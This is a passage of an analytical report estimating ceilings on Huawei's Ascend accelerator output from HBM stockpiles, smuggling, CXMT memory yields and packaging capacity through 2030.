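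Huawei's past production narrows the possibilities a little, because Huawei cannot have used more memory than it had. If it used no smuggled stacks, its share of the stockpile multiplied by its packaging yield must be at least 47 percent (0.76 ÷ 1.625) for it to have built as many accelerators as Epoch believes it did. Epoch's assumptions put this product at 64 percent. At the 75 percent packaging yield that industry sources reported in early 2025, Huawei must have received at least 62 percent of the stockpile.

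Estimates of cumulative output avoid much of the problem. If Huawei made 50,000 more 910Cs in 2025 than Epoch thinks, it had memory for 50,000 fewer in 2026, and the total over the two years is the same. A 10-point error in Huawei's share of the stockpile or its packaging yield changes that total by an eighth, compared with almost half for the remainder.

### Did the 13 million include memory already used?

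A more serious doubt concerns the starting balance. Epoch subtracts only production from late 2024 onward, which is correct if China still had all 13 million stacks then. But Patel and colleagues describe 13 million as the number China had procured, and Huawei was making Ascends throughout 2024, so some of those stacks may already have been inside finished accelerators.

SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei produced 507,000 units in 2024, and 152,000 units other than 910Cs in 2025. If those 152,000 were 910Bs, about half of the 300,000 units in Epoch's balance were made in late 2024, and the balance does not subtract the memory used by about 360,000 units made earlier that year. If all of those earlier units were 910Bs that used stacks from the 13 million, they took enough memory for another 180,000 910Cs, and Huawei began 2026 with enough for only 100,000.

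This could explain why SemiAnalysis expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch estimates that a substantial stock remains going into 2026. If the 2024 units are counted as 910Bs, the output SemiAnalysis gives for the two years would have used 9.8 million stacks at an 80 percent packaging yield, or 11.2 million at 70 percent. Other Chinese companies could easily have taken the rest.

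Huawei's plans suggest a larger supply. IEEE ComSoc reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026. At an 80 percent packaging yield, that would take 6 million stacks, more than twice the number left in Epoch's balance. Even if Huawei had received the entire stockpile, it would have had enough for only 540,000 910Cs. Huawei may have been counting on smuggled or Chinese-made memory, or it may have bought more than SemiAnalysis detected. But the plan dates from 2025, and a production target is weak evidence of how much memory Huawei has.

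### Estimating smuggled memory from revenue

Nobody has a count of the stacks that entered China after the ban. Epoch's figure comes from the revenue of the distributors CoAsia and Faraday. Patel and colleagues had argued in April 2025 that the companies were using the exemption for memory packaged with a processor, and that it was no coincidence that CoAsia's revenue had soared just after the ban. Epoch converts the unusual part of their revenue into memory:

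Smuggled memory (GB) = (revenue − normal revenue) ÷ price per GB

The method assumes a price of $15 per GB and again allocates 80 percent of the memory to Huawei. For 2025, it estimates enough memory for about 150,000 910Cs. Working backward from that estimate with the same assumptions gives 30 million GB, or about $450 million of excess revenue.

Epoch assumes that Huawei used this memory in the 910Cs it made in 2025, and so used fewer stacks from its stockpile that year, leaving enough for another 150,000 910Cs in 2026. Adding those to the 280,000 in the original balance gives Epoch's 2026 estimate of 430,000 910Cs. Epoch also includes 80,000 Ascend 950DTs that would use memory smuggled in 2026. About 15 percent of its 1.5 million units therefore depend on smuggling estimates that it says readers should treat as a scenario.

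The weakest assumption is that the excess revenue came from restricted memory. A distributor's sales can also jump because it won a new customer or because prices rose, and what counts as normal revenue is a matter of judgment. If half the excess had other causes, the 430,000 would fall to 355,000.

The price matters just as much. A fixed $15 per GB looks reasonable for 2025 but much too low for late 2026. Grunewald and Akula's valuation implies at least $9 per GB for the legal purchases of late 2024, and smugglers presumably charge more. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker said the price of a unit of HBM3E, a newer generation, had risen in a year from several hundred dollars to about $4,000, or $167 per GB for a 24 GB stack.

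Epoch's figure of 80,000 950DTs for 2026 implies about $180 million of excess revenue if the same 80 percent assumptions apply. At $15 per GB, that buys 500,000 stacks of 24 GB each. At $4,000 a stack, it buys only 45,000, enough for 7,200 950DTs. The true effect is probably smaller, because the price rose over the year and a distributor does not receive the full price that a broker charges in Shenzhen. But higher prices can still be mistaken for higher volume. Epoch elsewhere calls $15 "very conservative", which is true when estimating the cost of a given amount of smuggled memory, but a low price makes the estimated amount larger when it is calculated from revenue.

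The method also misses sellers that do not publish accounts. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that the distributors' revenue had returned to normal. They believed that this particular trade had stopped after they exposed it, but warned that other sources might exist. The Information later described a smuggler who runs a private chip-design company, whose sales would not appear in CoAsia's or Faraday's filings. Its report says that the full extent of the smuggling is unclear and that many stacks crack or warp when workshops separate them from the processors, a loss that Epoch's published method does not mention. An analyst who relied on the filings alone could therefore overestimate smuggling in early 2025 and underestimate it in late 2026.

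### Whether the stockpile is spent

The stockpile has probably run out, or nearly so, but the evidence is indirect. Epoch expected Huawei to use it up in 2026. At the 2025 rate of about 610,000 910Cs a year, memory for 280,000 chips would have lasted until about mid-June, and memory for 430,000 until about mid-September.

Reports from the autumn fit that timing. In September 2026, sources told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers increasingly relied on the grey market for HBM and typically paid several times the price outside China. A company with plenty of suitable memory in storage would have little reason to buy at those prices. The 910C's price had also risen, from about 90,000 yuan a board at the start of the year to more than 110,000.

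The price increase doesn't necessarily mean that Huawei has run out of HBM2E. Over the same period, the price of the 950PR, which probably contains no HBM, rose by a larger percentage, from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000. Strong demand for accelerators and the worldwide shortage of ordinary DRAM could explain both increases.

In November, Stan reported that Huawei had told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and had asked some of them to find the memory themselves. This is good evidence that Huawei is short of newer HBM, but weaker evidence about the stockpile, which is mostly HBM2E. Even the 950DT needs faster memory than that, so Huawei could have plenty of HBM2E left and still have to ask customers for newer stacks.

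Other companies may also still have some foreign memory. On Epoch's assumptions, they received 2.6 million stacks, almost as many as Huawei had left at the start of 2026. They have probably used many of these stacks in their own accelerators, but Huawei could try to buy the rest.

For a central estimate of 2027 production, it is reasonable to assume that no foreign HBM is left at the start of the year, but a ceiling should allow for some. If Huawei received the entire stockpile and 90 percent of its packages worked, it entered 2026 with enough memory for about 700,000 910Cs. If it then built the 430,000 that Epoch expects, it would have enough left for 270,000 more in 2027, not counting any smuggled memory.

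## Chinese-made memory and chips designed to need less of it

Once Huawei has used up its foreign memory, the amount of HBM it can get depends mainly on how much Chinese factories can make. Nobody publishes a count of the HBM stacks these factories produce, so analysts estimate output from the DRAM wafers that a factory sets aside for HBM. Huawei can also design its accelerators to need less HBM. It did so on a large scale in 2026, and about half of that year's Ascends probably contain none.

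### From DRAM wafers to stacks

The calculation resembles the one for logic dies, with an extra stage for stacking:

Stacks = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per stack × stacking yield

CXMT has not disclosed the size of its HBM dies. A typical HBM die is about 110 mm², and the formula used for logic dies gives about 580 dies of that size per wafer. The yields below are those Wang and colleagues model for CXMT's HBM3 in stacks of eight.

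| Step | Calculation | Result per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on the wafer | 110 mm² each | 580 |
| Working dies | × 35% | 203 |
| Sets of eight | ÷ 8 | 25.4 |
| Working stacks | × 70% | 17.8 |

Before packaging losses, one wafer therefore supplies enough memory for about four Ascend 950DTs or two 910Cs. If the die measured 130 mm², the wafer would supply 15 stacks. The count excludes the base die at the bottom of each stack, which CXMT would also have to make or buy.

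Based on the yields Wang and colleagues give, CXMT loses more output at the die stage than in stacking, though they call stacking its major obstacle. Raising the die yield to 85 percent, the low end of what they consider normal for a mature process of this generation, would multiply output by 2.4, while flawless stacking would multiply it by 1.43. Each failed stack wastes eight good dies, so stacking failures cause large losses even when they are less common.

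The 25 percent overall yield has some support from outside SemiAnalysis. Two people familiar with CXMT's plans put the yield of its newer HBM3E at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). If those figures cover the whole process, CXMT gets 15 to 22 stacks from a wafer and SK Hynix gets 51. If they cover only the dies, and 70 percent of stacks then work, CXMT gets 10 to 15.

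Taller stacks use up wafers faster. A 70 percent yield for eight-die stacks means that each die has about a 95.6 percent chance of being stacked successfully. At that rate, the yield for twelve-die stacks would fall to 59 percent, and a wafer would give about 10 of them. Huawei lists the 950DT with either 144 GB or 96 GB of memory at the same bandwidth. This difference in wafer use helps explain why Epoch AI assumes that the 2026 chips are the 96 GB version, with four stacks of eight dies instead of twelve. At these yields, a wafer supports almost 80 percent more chips of the 96 GB version.

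### How many wafers CXMT gives to HBM

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to nearly 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI bases its projections on this forecast but adjusts for capacity growth and production time, which cuts its 2026 figure by a factor of four.

The next table applies the same adjustments to later years. It assumes that capacity grows steadily within each year and that a wafer always gives 17.8 stacks.

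| Year | HBM wafers per month at year-end | Year-end rate × 12 | Wafers in time for that year's accelerators | Stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 360,000 | 90,000 | 1.6 million |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 660,000 | 385,000 | 6.8 million |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 1,200,000 | 726,000 | 12.9 million |

By 2027 the adjustment matters less, dividing the total by only 1.7.

The timing adjustment in the table could also explain nearly all of the gap between forecasts of China's 2026 supply, which ranged from 2 million to 7 million stacks. Without the adjustment, 360,000 wafers would give 6.4 million stacks. With it, the same factory at the same yields gives 1.6 million. A forecaster could also reach 7 million by expecting better yields. At SK Hynix's 70 percent yield, 7 million stacks would take only 138,000 wafers. At CXMT's modeled yield, they would take 394,000, or about 33,000 a month from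 the start of the year.

The higher forecast sometimes appears as 7 million "dies", but Grunewald divides it by the eight stacks in a 910C, which is correct only if the unit is stacks. Seven million dies would make at most 875,000 stacks. At a 70 percent packaging yield, that is enough for about 77,000 910Cs, while 7 million stacks would be enough for about 610,000.

Events so far support the low forecast. CXMT had delayed its HBM3 to the second half of 2026, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. In late October, one of Reuters' sources expected limited production of HBM3E to begin within two months. The Information's sources thought it had already begun in small quantities and that CXMT would expand it in 2027, according to Reuters' *Chinas CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips the Information reports*. If memory wafers take five months to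 become accelerators, those started in November would not be ready until April 2027, so even 1.6 million stacks may be too many for 2026.

CXMT has enough wafer capacity for HBM. Wang and colleagues expect its total capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, of which HBM would take less than a tenth. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2025 that CXMT could make tens of millions of stacks a year with under half its capacity. This is consistent with the yields above, at which 130,000 wafers a month would give about 28 million stacks a year. But CXMT would first have to equip ordinary DRAM lines for HBM, chiefly with tools that etch and fill the vertical holes through each die. Patel and colleagues noted that it could still buy leading tools for this step from Japan, and that older bonding machines would stack the dies more slowly but at little extra cost.

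CXMT also has a financial reason to limit HBM production, since ordinary DRAM earns it higher margins and provides more than three times as many bits per wafer, according to Wang and colleagues. They expect HBM production to grow anyway because the government wants it. A ceiling for 2027 or 2028 therefore depends partly on how hard Beijing pushes CXMT to give up profitable DRAM sales, which can't be determined by counting equipment.

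Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will get 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, 70 percent in 2027 and 65 percent in 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for the rest. Reuters reported that Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were already testing CXMT's HBM3E in the autumn. An analyst estimating a ceiling on Huawei's output should still assume that Huawei could get all of CXMT's HBM if the government insisted.

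### Other factories and Huawei's unnamed source

At least one Chinese company besides CXMT is working on HBM. *Chinese firms make headway in producing high bandwidth memory for AI chipsets* (Potkin and Baptista) reported that two chipmakers were already in the early stages of producing it, and described samples that CXMT had developed with the packaging company Tongfu. Epoch AI's model includes one smaller producer, XMC of Wuhan, and assumes that it makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. In 2026 that would be about 160,000 stacks, or enough memory for 32,000 950DTs.

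Epoch AI also expects the DRAM makers JHICC, in Fujian, and SwaySure, in Shenzhen, to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030. Press reports have linked SwaySure to Huawei, and some describe Huawei as controlling its own memory factories. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei wants to own the production of memory and packaging as well as logic. Output from a Huawei-owned memory factory would not appear in CXMT's accounts or in an estimate derived from them, though ownership by itself would not change the ceiling. A plant that processed 5,000 HBM wafers a month at CXMT's yields would supply enough memory in a year for about 210,000 950DTs, nearly as many as Epoch AI expects from all Chinese HBM in 2026.

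Huawei gives the memory in its newest chips its own brand names, HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT, but doesn't explain where or how it is made, as Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) notes. CXMT is the obvious candidate, and Wang and colleagues expect the two companies to produce a custom design that avoids the slower industry standard. The 950DT seems to need memory faster than standard HBM3, since its four stacks deliver 4 TB per second, or 1 TB each, while a standard HBM3 stack delivers about 0.8 TB. But one of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E in testing. Huawei could also be using memory from another Chinese factory or relabeled foreign dies. A teardown of a 950DT would probably identify the source, as one did for the 910C.

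The November 2026 program for ISSCC 2027, an engineering conference, lists a paper by a Huawei team in Shenzhen on a custom five-layer HBM with 4,096 data connections and built-in memory controllers, according to IT之家's *华为将在ISSCC 2027展示五层混合键合HBM、逻辑芯片3D堆叠等先进技术* (2026). Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026) reports that CXMT will also present memory research there.

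The new design has twice as many data connections as HBM4, the latest standard (王, 2026, *华为定制HBM方案曝光*). With more connections, a stack can reach the same bandwidth while each connection runs more slowly, which suits a manufacturer whose memory is slower than its competitors'. It is unclear whether the design is related to the memory in the Ascend line, and Huawei will not present the details until February 16, 2027.

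Huawei's method of joining the layers could lower yield because it bonds whole wafers before cutting them, so bad dies can't be removed first. If 35 percent of the dies on each wafer worked and failures were independent, only about 0.5 percent of five-layer stacks would have no bad layer. At 90 percent per wafer, the share would be 59 percent. Spare memory cells can make some faulty dies usable, but the method still needs much better wafers than CXMT's HBM lines appear to produce. However, Epoch AI finds that the machines for bonding whole wafers fall outside the export controls, and another Chinese memory maker, YMTC, already uses this kind of bonding in its flash memory.

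### The Ascend 950PR and its slower memory

Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same compute die. The 950DT has the fast HiZQ memory. The 950PR has 128 GB of HiBL, with a bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second.

Huawei describes HiBL as high-bandwidth memory too, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones. A purported photograph of the 950PR shows the memory too far from the compute dies to be HBM. In addition, the chip was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT's HBM output was tiny and its LPDDR output was large. Epoch AI says CXMT may instead have designed a custom or hybrid memory for Huawei.

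The number of wafers required supports the view that HiBL is not ordinary HBM. Huawei reportedly planned 750,000 950PRs for 2026, which would need 96 million GB of memory. If a wafer yields 17.8 HBM stacks of 24 GB, or about 430 GB, the plan would take about 225,000 HBM wafers, two and a half times the 90,000 that CXMT could contribute that year. Ordinary DRAM yields at least three times as much memory per wafer. At three times, the plan would need about 75,000 wafers, or roughly 6,000 a month, which is a little over 2 percent of CXMT's capacity at the end of 2025.

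CXMT's LPDDR also appears to be fast enough. Its LPDDR5X runs at up to 10,667 megabits per second, matching the phone memory of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026). If that is the rate of each data connection, as is usual for such figures, the 950PR's 1.6 TB per second would require 1,200 connections, compared with 1,024 in a single standard HBM3 stack.

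Counting HBM stacks therefore cannot bound the number of 950PRs. Ordinary DRAM supply does limit it, but only at a high level. A tenth of CXMT's wafer output at the end-of-2025 rate would provide enough memory for more than 3 million 950PRs a year, so logic dies or packaging would probably run short first.

The drawback of this design is lower bandwidth. The 910C has the same 128 GB of memory but can read it twice as fast, and the 950DT has two and a half times the 950PR's bandwidth. Bandwidth matters less in prefill, the first stage of answering a request to a language model, when the chip processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches. It matters more in decode, the second stage, when the chip produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and must read the model's weights again for each token. A 950PR needs 80 milliseconds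 to read its full memory once, and a 910C needs 40. If every token required a full read, the 950PR could produce at most 12.5 tokens a second for one user. Serving many users together spreads each read among them, but the 950PR remains at a disadvantage.

In 2025, Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them at scale. Huawei responded by dividing the work between two chips. It sells the 950PR for prefill and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode and training. This division makes technical sense, and Nvidia sells a chip with specifications similar to the 950PR's, the RTX Pro 6000. But buyers of the 950PR still need other chips for decode, so the HBM shortage continues to limit how many complete systems Huawei's customers can build.

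### Epoch AI's mix for 2026

Epoch AI adds up the chips that each source of memory could support. The 430,000 910Cs use what remained of the foreign stockpile, including stacks left over because smuggled memory was used instead in 2025. The last two columns below give each chip's rated performance multiplied by the number of chips of that type.

| Chip | Memory source | Units | Bandwidth per chip | Share of computing power | Share of memory bandwidth |
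|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably CXMT, LPDDR-like | 750,000 | 1.6 TB/s | 43% | 31% |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 3.2 TB/s | 38% | 36% |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC HBM | 240,000 | 4 TB/s | 14% | 25% |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 4 TB/s | 5% | 8% |

Half of the units thus provide less than a third of the bandwidth. Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on Chinese HBM, so a large error in the estimate of CXMT's output would have changed the 2026 total only modestly. The same error would matter far more from 2027 because the stockpile will probably be gone.

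The wafer calculation gives a similar number of 950DTs. Huawei gets 75 percent of the 90,000 usable CXMT wafers, and XMC adds the equivalent of another 10 percent of that total. At 17.8 stacks per wafer, four stacks per chip and an 80 percent packaging yield, the result is about 270,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's 240,000. The agreement shows the method is consistent, but both figures use SemiAnalysis's wafer path, so an error in that path would affect both.

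Both may be too high for 2026, because Huawei has scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter. Epoch AI expected mass production to start in the second half, which would require about 53,000 chips a month to reach 320,000 by December. If production began only in October, Huawei would need to make more than 100,000 a month of a new chip that uses new memory. Without any 950DTs, the total for the year would be 1.18 million units, and computing power would be about a fifth lower. Most of the missing chips would presumably be made in 2027.

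### What prices reveal about the shortage

The 950DT's price rose 20 to 50 percent in two months. Reuters' sources said that over the same period Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20 to 30 percent, and that two smaller rivals, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, made similar increases. Iluvatar also diverted chips meant for its own use to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

The prices of Huawei's two versions of the 950 are better evidence that memory is the scarce input, because both versions use the same compute die. In September a 950PR card sold for more than 80,000 yuan, while Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 for a 950DT. A shortage of compute dies should add about the same amount to both prices. The gap of roughly 170,000 yuan, or $25,000, must therefore come mainly from the memory and from what customers will pay for the extra bandwidth.

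Black-market prices could explain much of that gap. Four units of HBM3E would cost $16,000 at November's price of $4,000 each. The comparison is rough, because the 950DT was not yet on sale and Huawei can charge more for a better product even when it costs little more to make. But it suggests that Epoch AI's assumed price of about $20,000 for a 950DT was too low, at least for buyers in late 2026.

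CXMT's decision to start producing HBM3E also suggests that advanced memory is scarce in China. Most of what it makes will fail, and the same wafers would earn more as ordinary DRAM. Reuters' sources attributed the decision to chipmakers' difficulty in getting enough advanced memory to increase output. They also expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than the foreign equivalent. Government pressure could also explain the decision, but the government would have little reason to apply it if memory were plentiful.

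### The Ascend 960DT needs more memory

Huawei's next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will make the memory shortage harder to avoid because it has three times as much memory as the smaller 950DT. The chip is due in the first quarter of 2027 and has 288 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 9.6 TB per second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

A given supply of HBM will support correspondingly fewer accelerators. On the wafer path above, and with Epoch AI's 70 percent share for Huawei plus XMC's output, Chinese HBM would support about 1.1 million 950DTs in 2027, at 96 GB each. If Huawei put the same amount of memory into 960DTs, it could make only about 365,000. Huawei's roadmap gives the 960DT twice the performance of the 950DT, so total computing power would fall by about a third, from about 550,000 H100-equivalents to 370,000. Even if the memory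 supply were known exactly, an estimate of the number of chips could be wrong by a factor of three without knowing the mix of models.

These are central estimates. The 2027 limit would instead be about 2.5 million 950DTs if Huawei got all of CXMT's HBM, 45 percent of dies and 80 percent of stacks worked, and 90 percent of packages survived assembly. A strict ceiling would be higher still, because CXMT could convert its DRAM lines faster than Wang and colleagues expect.

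CXMT's memory also can't yet match the speed of foreign HBM3E, and the 960DT needs 2.4 times the bandwidth of its predecessor. This makes it easier to believe the claim in The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* that Huawei asked some customers to find foreign memory for the chip. Stan, who summarized the article on November 4, 2026, also quotes TechRadar's criticism that it relies on anonymous dealers and reports no shipment volumes or seizures. The article is therefore useful evidence of a shortage, but analysts can't use it to estimate how many 960DTs Huawei will make.

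If customers do supply memory, counting it becomes even harder, because the stacks would reach Huawei through many buyers, each with its own smugglers. Huawei's own purchases would also be weaker evidence of its output.

### Projections for 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI's median projection is that Huawei could produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, which would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. That is about a million 960DT accelerators, since each should roughly equal one H100. The projection excludes chips like the 950PR and any chips made with smuggled memory.

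It also depends on CXMT improving its yields. At the 2026 yields, the wafers expected for 2028 would support only about 650,000 H100-equivalents. To reach a million with everything else unchanged, CXMT would need an overall yield of about 37 percent instead of 25. Epoch AI expects better yields by then, and 37 percent would still be far below SK Hynix's current yield.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. By that measure, its output of chips with Chinese-made HBM would rise from 0.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2028, or from 1.4 to 3.2 percent of Nvidia's output.

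Epoch AI divides the gap in computing power between Nvidia and Huawei into memory supply and computing power per GB of memory. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per GB, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028, the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per GB grows to 9 times, so the total gap is still about 100 times. The 2028 estimate is especially uncertain because Nvidia has not settled how much memory its chips will carry that year.

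Only smuggling on an implausible scale would change this conclusion. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories could provide in 2028, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled HBM would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 per GB, a small fraction of recent black-market prices.

Another chip like the 950PR could have a larger effect, because ordinary DRAM is much easier to obtain. Huawei's roadmap through 2029 includes no further move toward ordinary DRAM, but Epoch AI notes that a severe shortage could change the roadmap. Even Nvidia is reducing the memory in next year's flagship because of cost and limited supply. New software methods that need less bandwidth would also make slower memory more useful.

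Epoch AI has a much rougher estimate for 2030 that uses deliberately optimistic inputs. It assumes that by the end of that year China will start 2 million DRAM wafers a month, though some analysts expect only 1.4 million, and will use 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times the HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Under these assumptions, Huawei would produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

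The result depends heavily on the assumed specifications of a chip that does not exist yet. Epoch AI assumes that in 2030 Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, which would have eight times the computing power of a 950 and 384 GB of memory. That is three times as much computing power per GB as the 960DT. If Huawei needed as much memory per unit of computing power as it plans for 2027, the same HBM would support only 4 million to 6 million H100-equivalents.

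Logic dies might also run short before memory. At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone-chip illustration, one SMIC wafer provides enough dies for about 25 Ascend 950s, which equal 13 H100s. After packaging losses, making 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents would take roughly 97,000 to 145,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next-generation process to be 20 percent denser, which would reduce that to 81,000 to 121,000. SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, and phone chips and rival accelerators will need some of them. If Chinese HBM production grows as fast as this scenario assumes, SMIC will have to expand considerably and improve its yields before Huawei can use all of that memory.

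## Packaging capacity as a ceiling

Every accelerator with HBM goes through packaging, where a factory joins its logic dies and memory stacks. A count of finished packages would therefore include units with Taiwanese dies, smuggled memory or silicon from an unidentified factory. This makes packaging an attractive stage at which to count accelerators, but the public data on packaging are poor, and Chinese companies can add packaging capacity faster than they can add logic or memory capacity.

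### The steps from die to finished package

The prospectus of SJ Semiconductor, a packaging company in Jiangyin, describes the packaging process in detail, and Chen and Li (2025) summarize it for a Chinese brokerage in *核心新股周巡礼系列 9*. A factory first plates tiny metal bumps onto the finished logic wafer to serve as electrical contacts, then probes each die with needles to find the ones that work.

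The interposer starts as a separate silicon wafer. The factory etches deep holes in it, fills them with copper, adds layers of wiring and grinds the back until the copper shows. It then places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on the interposer. Next, it mounts the interposer on a substrate, a small board that spreads the interposer's contacts far enough apart to connect to an ordinary circuit board. The factory then tests the whole package under power.

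HBM needs an interposer because it exchanges data over thousands of closely spaced wires, which an ordinary circuit board cannot accommodate. The interposer can be a solid piece of silicon, fine wiring in an organic material, or a design that embeds small silicon bridges where two dies meet. SJ Semiconductor's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), its half-year report, lists the solid silicon version in mass production, the organic version in small trial runs and the bridge version as fully validated. Counting only solid silicon interposers would miss accelerators that use the other two types.

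### Who packages China's accelerators

SJ began in 2014 as a joint venture between SMIC and JCET, China's leading packaging company, according to Huajin Securities' *盛合晶微（688820.SH） 新股覆盖研究* (2026). SMIC sold its stake in 2021. By 2024 SJ had about 85 percent of mainland China's revenue from 2.5D packaging, which places dies side by side on an interposer. Other mainland companies, including JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, shared the remaining 15 percent.

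Those shares cover only packaging that one company sells to another. If a Huawei affiliate packages Ascends for Huawei, the work may produce no reported revenue. Some of the other companies' new capacity will also go into making memory rather than attaching it. Patel and colleagues report that JCET and Tongfu are building lines to etch the vertical holes in CXMT's memory wafers and stack the dies.

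No good public figure exists for how many accelerators these companies can package today. The closest substitute is SJ's expansion plan. SJ's prospectus describes two projects that its share sale would help fund. One would cost 8.4 billion yuan and add 16,000 wafers a month of multi-chip packaging capacity. The other would add 4,000 wafers a month of capacity for stacking chips vertically.

### From interposer wafers to accelerators

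Packaging capacity in wafers converts to accelerators as follows:

Units per year = interposer wafers per month × 12 × interposers per wafer × packaging yield

An Ascend 910C has two logic dies of 665 mm² and eight memory stacks of roughly 110 mm², which together cover about 2,210 mm². With some space between them, they need an interposer of perhaps 2,500 mm², or 50 mm on each side. That is just within SJ's limit for silicon interposers, which is about three times the 858 mm² that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

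Drawing 50 mm squares on a 300 mm circle shows that 21 such interposers fit on a wafer. The formula for logic dies gives 15, but it is inaccurate for pieces this large, and a ceiling should use the higher number. The Ascend 950DT has smaller dies and only four stacks, so the table assumes an interposer 40 mm on each side.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Interposers per wafer | 21 | 34 |
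| Interposers per year from 16,000 wafers a month | 4.0 million | 6.5 million |
| Finished units at 70% yield | 2.8 million | 4.6 million |
| Finished units at 80% yield | 3.2 million | 5.2 million |

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate includes 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. At an 80 percent yield, these chips would need about 3,100 interposer wafers a month, less than a fifth of what this one project would add.

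The 16,000 wafers are the project's capacity once it is finished, not capacity in 2026. Some of that capacity would go to phone processors and to customers other than Huawei, but the figure excludes SJ's existing lines and everything its competitors own.

SJ's revenue gives a rough estimate of how many packages it makes now. Huajin Securities puts SJ's total 2025 revenue at 6.52 billion yuan. Multi-chip packaging brought in 56 percent of revenue in the first half of that year, and the same share for the whole year would be about 3.7 billion yuan. That would equal about 730,000 packages at 5,000 yuan each, or 1.8 million at 2,000 yuan each. Both prices are assumptions, and the revenue includes some from cheaper phone packages.

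The price per package can also change for reasons unrelated to the market. In the first half of 2025, more of SJ's customers supplied their own interposers, according to Chen and Li. SJ presumably charges less when it does not buy the interposer, so its revenue could stay flat while the number of packages rises.

### How the packaging yield moves the other ceilings

In their models, Grunewald assumes that 70 percent of packages work, and Epoch AI assumes 80 percent. CSIS's industry sources put the figure at 75 percent in early 2025. Because packaging comes last, its yield limits how many finished chips China can get from its supplies of logic and memory. Raising the yield from 70 to 80 percent raises both the logic and memory ceilings by 14 percent.

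| Supply for 910Cs | 70% yield | 80% yield | 90% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 million pairs of logic dies | 3.3 million | 3.8 million | 4.2 million |
| 7 million memory stacks | 610,000 | 700,000 | 790,000 |
| 2 million memory stacks | 175,000 | 200,000 | 225,000 |

The ceiling from the foreign memory stockpile is more sensitive to yield, because a lower yield also means Huawei used more stacks on the accelerators it has already built.

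Using a single yield for every model is also too simple, because models differ in how many pieces must be attached. Suppose packages fail only because a die or stack attaches badly, and each attachment is independent. A 910C has ten pieces to attach, so an 80 percent yield means that each attachment succeeds 97.8 percent of the time. At that rate, a 950DT, with six pieces, would have a yield of 87 percent. If the 910C's yield were 70 percent, the 950DT's would be 81 percent.

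Real packages fail in other ways too. Large interposers tend to warp, for example, which also favors the smaller chip. Models that use the 910C's yield for the 950DT therefore probably underestimate how many 950DTs a given supply of memory can support.

Later chips will be harder to package. Huawei's roadmap calls for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to have four times the performance of the 950. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise transistor density by only 20 percent, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package. If added silicon supplied all of the gain that density doesn't, total logic die area would grow from about 800 mm² to about 2,700 mm². The dies would not fit on SJ's largest silicon interposer, even without memory.

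SJ may have a solution in the bridge-based process it finished developing in the first half of 2026, which is for packages six times the size of a single lithography exposure. Only about eight interposers of that size fit on a wafer, so the planned 16,000 wafers a month would support 1.2 million units a year at an 80 percent yield, and the yield would probably be lower. TSMC's roadmap includes packages the size of 5.5 exposures in 2026 and 14 in 2028. Packaging could therefore limit the performance of each Ascend chip before it limits how many Huawei can make.

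### What sales of bonding machines reveal

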